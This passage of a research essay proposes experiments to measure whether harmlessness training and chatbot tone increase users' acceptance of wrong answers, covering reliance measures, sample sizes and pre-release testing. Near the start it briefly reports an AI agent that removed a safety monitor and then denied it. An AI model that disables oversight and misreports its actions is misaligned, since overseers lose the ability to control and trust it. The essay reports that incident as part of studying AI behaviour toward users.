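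OpenAI retired most of its detailed guidance on style and now wants the model to adapt to what people prefer. Naveed and Fain and Kim's team found that people don't always prefer the more accurate or more candid model. If users prefer a style that makes mistakes harder to notice, a model that adapts to their taste may increase overreliance, even though it is meant to be honest about the facts.

Neither document is evidence of how the models behave. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) points out that only a week before the update, OpenAI had said that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Both companies want their models to admit when they don't know something, but in the Artificial Analysis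 tests, leading models from both often guessed instead of declining to answer.

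## How could the effect be measured?

A direct test needs two models that differ only in harmlessness training, and a way to tell whether people rely too much on either of them. Researchers can measure reliance in several ways, and the same experiment can show an effect on one measure and none on another.

### Eight ways to measure one user

A user could answer 20 yes-or-no questions, see a chatbot's answer to each one, and then give a final answer. The chatbot would be right on 12 questions and wrong on 8.

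| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right at first | 6 questions; user keeps all 6 answers | 4 questions; user keeps 3 answers and gives up 1 |
| User wrong at first | 6 questions; user switches to the chatbot's answer on 3 | 4 questions; user keeps all 4 answers |

The next table applies the main measures to this user. Weight on advice is how far someone moves from their first answer towards the chatbot's, so the question must have a numerical answer. Here the user first thinks that cooked rice keeps for 3 days, reads the chatbot's answer of "ten days" and settles on 6.5 days.

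| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | Sum of ratings ÷ number of statements rated | (5 + 6 + 5 + 4) ÷ 4 = 5 out of 7 |
| Acceptance of right answers | Right answers accepted ÷ right answers seen | 9 ÷ 12 = 75% |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | Wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers seen | 5 ÷ 8 = 63% |
| Weight on advice | (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer) | (6.5 − 3) ÷ (10 − 3) = 0.5 |
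| Relative AI reliance | Switches to right advice ÷ cases where the user was wrong at first and the advice was right | 3 ÷ 6 = 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept ÷ cases where the user was right at first and the advice was wrong | 3 ÷ 4 = 75% |
| Confidence gap | Average confidence − share of final answers that are right | 80% − 60% = 20 points |
| Checking rate | Answers checked elsewhere ÷ answers seen | 5 ÷ 20 = 25% |

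Trust ratings are the easiest measure to collect but the hardest to interpret. A rating of 5 out of 7 can't show whether trust is too high, because points on the scale don't correspond to levels of accuracy. It would be better to ask users how many of the 20 answers they think were right. If 12 were right, a user who says 16 has overestimated the chatbot by 4 answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how well people rely on AI advice and concludes that trust ratings do not show whether that reliance is appropriate.

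Acceptance rates measure the effect more directly, and sensitivity (d′) and acceptance bias (c) can be calculated from them. But acceptance rates also count it as reliance when the user had already reached the same answer alone. The user in the example accepted five wrong answers but had chosen four of them before seeing the chatbot's reply, so the chatbot changed the user's mind for the worse only once.

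Ibrahim and colleagues note that weight on advice suits numerical estimates, while simple agreement does not. But it has a different limitation, because it measures how far users move towards the advice and not whether they should have. Moving halfway towards another estimate is often sensible, but in the rice example it takes the user from a safe answer to a dangerous one. Researchers would have to calculate the measure separately for good and bad advice. They would also have to leave out cases in which the first answer already matched the advice, since the formula would then divide by zero.

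### Separating persuasion from coincidence

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed the two relative measures in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* to deal with coincidental agreement. The measures exclude every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. Passi and colleagues describe the AI-reliance measure more loosely, as the share of correct AI answers that people agree with. That definition would give 75% in the example instead of 50%, so results from papers that use different definitions are not comparable.

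Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had influenced the AI.

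| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust rating, out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

Explanations made people more willing to take good advice (p = .05) but did not change their trust ratings. A study that collected only ratings would have found no effect.

The two relative measures can also mislead when read separately. Participants without explanations had a self-reliance of 72%, meaning they switched to wrong advice 28% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues took this as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, but the same participants switched to right advice only 30% of the time. They were reluctant to switch at all and could barely tell when they should. With explanations, participants switched to wrong advice 31% of the time and to right advice 39% of the time, which suggests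 slightly better judgment.

Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that asking people for a first answer may make them resist the advice more, because they have already thought about the question. Earlier research suggests that this reduces overreliance. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this two-step procedure, so much of the literature may understate overreliance. The procedure also fits chatbots poorly, because people often ask a chatbot when they have no answer of their own.

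Researchers don't need first answers if they randomly assign people to two tones, because about as many people in each group would have chosen the chatbot's wrong answers anyway. These coincidental matches raise both acceptance rates about equally, so the difference between the rates still measures the effect of tone. A third group that answers the questions without a chatbot would show how often people choose those wrong answers on their own.

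### Confidence and checking

The confidence gap shows whether people know how well they are doing overall. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface for reviewing the work of AI agents helped people find errors faster and made them more confident in their decisions, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. However, a user who is 60% sure of every answer and right 60% of the time has no gap but can't tell which answers are wrong. Researchers therefore also need to test whether people are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

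It is easier to ask users whether they check a model's answers than to observe them doing it. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States, many of whom reported checking what AI systems told them. People may overstate how much they check. Some participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said that they verified everything but accepted a model's summaries uncritically.

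Logs avoid that problem. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes an experiment that recorded whether people followed a model's links or searched the web themselves, as well as their agreement, accuracy and time. But logging can deter participants. Yazan and colleagues report that most people who started their warmth quiz left after the introduction, mainly because it required a browser extension, and that some who stayed may have used another window to avoid tracking.

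Users who rarely check answers don't necessarily trust a chatbot too much. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues against treating checking as the opposite of trust, since a chatbot user can quickly compare sources, ask again or request an explanation. People may do so out of habit. A more useful measure is the share of wrong answers that users accept without checking. If the user in the example had first checked one of the five wrong answers they accepted, that share would be 4 of 8, or 50%.

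### When ratings and behavior disagree

The hotel-review experiment changed behavior without changing trust. *PaperTrail* (2026) found the opposite pattern when it tested an interface that matches each claim in a model's answer with evidence from research papers. People trusted the model less with the interface, but their reliance (p = .31) and confidence did not change significantly. With only 26 participants, the study could have missed a real change. Some participants also did little editing under time pressure, which would hide any effect of their doubts.

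People can also recognize a mistake without acting differently. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They agreed less with the planted errors than with the correct ratings (average scores of 2.73 and 3.85). Yet they revised their own ratings about as rarely after an error (21% of the time) as after a correct rating (17%). An experiment that asks people how accurate an answer seems, as Nahar's team did with refusals, could therefore miss changes in how they use it.

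A study of harmlessness training should use how often users accept wrong answers as its main outcome, and also measure how often they accept right ones. Users' ratings, confidence and checking can help explain a change in acceptance, but they can't substitute for measuring it.

### Training the two versions

Researchers would start with a base model, one with no post-training, and train two versions of it on the same helpfulness data. One version would also get harmlessness data. The other would get the same number of extra examples of ordinary requests, because results from Kashyap's team suggest that extra training alone may improve a model's answers. Two training runs on identical data can still produce somewhat different models, so it would be safer to train several pairs and check whether the results are consistent.

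Both versions would then answer a few thousand factual questions with known answers, to measure how often each one is wrong and how often it declines to answer. As an inexpensive preliminary test, readers could try to sort the answers by version without being told which version wrote which. If they can't, harmlessness training has probably not changed the model's manner on ordinary questions enough for users to notice. Any effect on reliance would then have to come mainly from refusals or from the content of the answers.

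If readers can tell the versions apart, the next step is to separate what each version claims from how it sounds. A third model would reduce each answer to its claims, including any stated uncertainty, and then write them out twice, once in each version's manner. Every answer has to be rewritten, even when it keeps its original manner, because otherwise people would be comparing edited text with unedited text.

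This produces four groups of participants:

| | Manner of the version without harmlessness data | Manner of the version with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of the version without harmlessness data | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Claims of the version with it | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Each person would see 30 answers, 21 right and 9 wrong, and choose a final answer to each question. Two more groups would see the models' unedited answers in their natural mix of right and wrong. This would show the overall effect of the training, including any change in accuracy.

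### Testing refusals separately

A separate part of the experiment would test whether seeing the chatbot refuse harmful requests affects trust in its later answers. Before the factual questions, participants would send the chatbot three prepared requests and see it refuse them. These requests would be plainly dangerous, unlike the harmless-looking ones that Zheng's team used.

A comparison group would send three ordinary requests and get answers. But dangerous requests might make people wary however the chatbot responds, so a second comparison group would read the same dangerous requests without seeing any reply. All three groups would then see identical factual answers.

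### What each comparison would show

Before collecting data, the researchers would have to say what they are estimating and what would count against the hypothesis that harmlessness training increases misplaced reliance. A nonsignificant result alone wouldn't count against it, because a small study can miss a large effect. In the table, the smallest rise that counts as important is five percentage points.

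| Comparison | Quantity estimated | Result against the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited answers from the two versions | Change in wrong answers accepted per 100 questions | No rise, or a fall, with the margin of error excluding any important rise |
| Groups 2 and 4 with groups 1 and 3 | Effect of manner on acceptance, with the claims fixed | The margin of error excludes a five-point rise for wrong answers |
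| Groups 3 and 4 with groups 1 and 2 | Effect of claims on acceptance, with the manner fixed | The same, for mistakes that training might make more convincing |
| After harm refusals, with each comparison group | Effect of seeing refusals on acceptance of later answers | The margin of error excludes a five-point rise for wrong answers |

These results could conflict. For example, the model's tone might make users more likely to accept wrong answers, while harmlessness training reduces errors by enough to compensate. The hypothesis would then hold for tone but not for the training as a whole.

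### How many people would it take?

The number depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. For two acceptance rates, p₁ and p₂, the usual formula is

judgments per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For a rise from 25% to 30%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250.

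This calculation assumes that every judgment is independent, but nine judgments from one person are not, since some people are more trusting than others. With m judgments per person and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For nine wrong answers and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.6, so each group needs about 3,250 judgments, or roughly 360 people. The correlation is a guess that a pilot study should check. At 0.1 each group would need 250 people, and at 0.3 about 470.

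The four groups that cross claims with manner could have 180 people each, because the test of manner compares one pair of groups with the other pair. Testing whether manner matters more for one version's claims than for the other's requires about 720 people per group to detect a five-point difference between the two effects.

A sample of 360 would also make a null result informative. If manner had no effect, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 3.4 points, and the experiment would rule out a five-point rise about 80% of the time.

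Few experiments have been this large. Those in the review by Raees and Papangelis averaged 309 people in total. The warmth quiz by Yazan and colleagues had about 100 people per group and three wrong answers each. Under the same assumptions, it could reliably detect only a rise of about 12 points or more.

The calculation also does not account for some wrong answers being more believable than others. If everyone saw the same nine wrong answers, the result might apply only to those nine. Drawing each person's questions at random from a large pool would reduce this problem, provided the analysis allows for differences between questions.

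### Would people notice rarer mistakes?

Answers were wrong 30% of the time in the experiment by Pak's team, and half the time in the experiments by Kim's team and in the warmth quiz. People who ask a good chatbot everyday questions probably encounter mistakes much less often, so they may check its answers less. This is sensible when checking takes effort, but it makes them less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

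*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 193 people who chose uncrewed vehicles for 120 missions. A decision aid recommended one of two vehicles and was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions. Trust was clearly higher with the more reliable aid (3.14 out of 5, compared with 2.30). But overall, people rejected wrong recommendations about equally often at both reliability levels (p = .11 for the difference).

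People rejected a smaller share of the more reliable aid's wrong recommendations only when the aid showed its calculations in full. They then rejected 65%, compared with 76% for the less reliable aid (p = .02, apparently from a one-sided test). Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people stopped reading the calculations closely. The 65% figure is rough because the more reliable aid made at most 12 errors per person, and some of those did not affect its recommendation.

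Other research on automation mostly points the same way. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, and describes a study in which people caught more failures when reliability was lower. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a study in which more experienced recruiters did better with lower-quality AI, apparently because good AI led them to put in less effort. But *Transparent systems, opaque results* concludes from earlier work that people depend on reliable aids more than on unreliable ones, but still less than they should.

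An AI system's mistake may be more persuasive after a run of right answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. The supposed AI system was right about the first 10 mammograms, to establish its credibility, and wrong about 12 of the next 40. When it was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Every radiologist saw the 10 right answers first, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the fall they caused.

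When mistakes are rare, users can miss a larger share of them and still accept fewer in total. If a chatbot is wrong 35 times in 100 and users accept 24% of its wrong answers, they accept about 8 mistakes. If it is wrong 10 times in 100 and they accept 35%, they accept 3 or 4. The important question for the experiment is whether tone has a larger effect when people have stopped expecting mistakes, which none of these studies tested.

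Testing it would need more participants, because each person sees fewer wrong answers. The table repeats the earlier calculation for people who each see 30 answers.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Wrong answers per person | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9 | 360 |
| 90% | 3 | 580 |
| 97% | 1 | 1,250 |

A reasonable compromise would be to run the main experiment at 70% and repeat only the test of manner at 90%.

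### What happens over weeks of use?

People may get used to a polite manner and stop noticing it, or they may come to rely on it. A single session can't show which happens. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time.

The longer studies suggest that chatbots tend to gain people's confidence. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants found a chatbot more competent and useful over successive sessions, and felt closer to it, in every version the researchers tested. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a month-long study of how people judge news with an AI's help. According to Cramer in *AI's impact on cognitive ability*, the study had 67 participants. A measure of how often they agreed with the AI in conversation rose from 23.0% to 28.5%. They also questioned it more, with the rate rising from 12.8% to 17.7%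 after two weeks before falling to 15.6% by the end.

Neither result establishes overreliance. Rising agreement is reasonable if the AI is usually right, and people may see a chatbot as more useful because they have learned how to use it.

Warnings might lose their effect over the same period. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) hypothesizes that disclaimers work best on new users or in short interactions. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) adds that users may read "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty instead of a reason for caution. If so, frequently repeating a warning could raise trust.

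A longer version of the proposed experiment would be feasible. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a trial with 1,400 adults, in which 84.3% of those who used an AI completed all 12 conversations over three weeks. At that rate, researchers would need to recruit about 430 people per group to finish with 360. They could plant a few wrong answers in the first week and a few more in the third, then test whether the effect of manner had grown or faded.

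### Hedges, feedback and stakes

Rewriting an answer's tone can change its meaning, as the phrase about "polite further inquiry" did in the experiment by Pak's team. Two people who don't know which answers are right should therefore compare every rewritten pair, not just a sample, for lost facts, added doubt and differences in length. Harmlessness training may itself teach a model to hedge, so removing hedges makes the test of manner cleaner but also removes part of what the training does. The groups that see unedited answers are included partly to capture that effect.

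Participants should get feedback only at the end, because feedback after every trial, as in the politeness and vehicle experiments, can teach them how often to expect mistakes. The researchers would then have to correct every false answer they had shown, and they should avoid subjects where a false belief could do harm before they correct it.

Low stakes are harder to fix. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that people comparing faces did much worse when an AI's prediction was wrong, but cautions that they may have agreed with the AI more readily because their mistakes had no consequences. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct decision. Researchers could create a stronger incentive by deducting money for wrong answers and letting people pay a small fee to look up the correct one, which would also show how much people value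 checking. The stakes would still be much lower than when a wrong answer could cause food poisoning.

### Testing before each release

Developers already test new models for accuracy and safety, and tests of how models treat users are starting to appear. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* presents more than 800 measures of model behavior, such as whether a model makes value judgments on a user's behalf. The first release covers ten models in 48,540 conversations, in which one model plays the user and another judges the result. The models showed desirable behavior in 68.7% of tests and avoided undesirable behavior in 53.1%.

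These scores don't directly measure reliance, since no real user took part. MIT Media Lab acknowledges this and describes linking the scores to outcomes for real people as an essential next step. Developers' own reports may not test reliance either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense searched nine of them for calibration results but did not look for tests of user reliance, so their review doesn't show whether any of the nine includes one.

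A developer could run a small version of the proposed experiment before each release:

1. Keep a private pool of factual questions, including subjects on which the model is weak, and replace some of them each time.
2. Collect right and wrong answers from the new model and the current one, in their own words.
3. Show them to people who don't know which model wrote them, with extra wrong answers so that each person sees enough.
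4. Multiply each model's real error rate by the share of its wrong answers that people accept.
5. Publish that figure for each subject, along with the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong ones accepted without checking.

If each person saw nine wrong answers, about 95 people per model would be enough to detect a rise from 25% to 35% in the share accepted. Detecting a five-point rise would take the full 360. If the share rises, the developer could test the version trained without harmlessness data to see whether that data is responsible.

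Conversation logs can add to this after release, though they can't replace it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* identifies five patterns of behavior associated with overreliance, as a step towards detecting it during use. The Decoder reports that Anthropic searched conversations with Claude for signs that the model might undermine users' independence, and found reliance and dependency in about 1 in 2,500 interactions. Such searches find people who visibly rely on a chatbot, but miss those who believe a wrong answer and leave without writing anything more.

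Ibrahim and colleagues recommend measuring what happens to users, if necessary days or weeks later, as well as what they accept. A developer could ask a small random sample of consenting users, a few days after they asked a factual question, whether they had acted on the answer and whether they had checked it first. Experts could then grade the answers to show how often users had acted on a wrong one.
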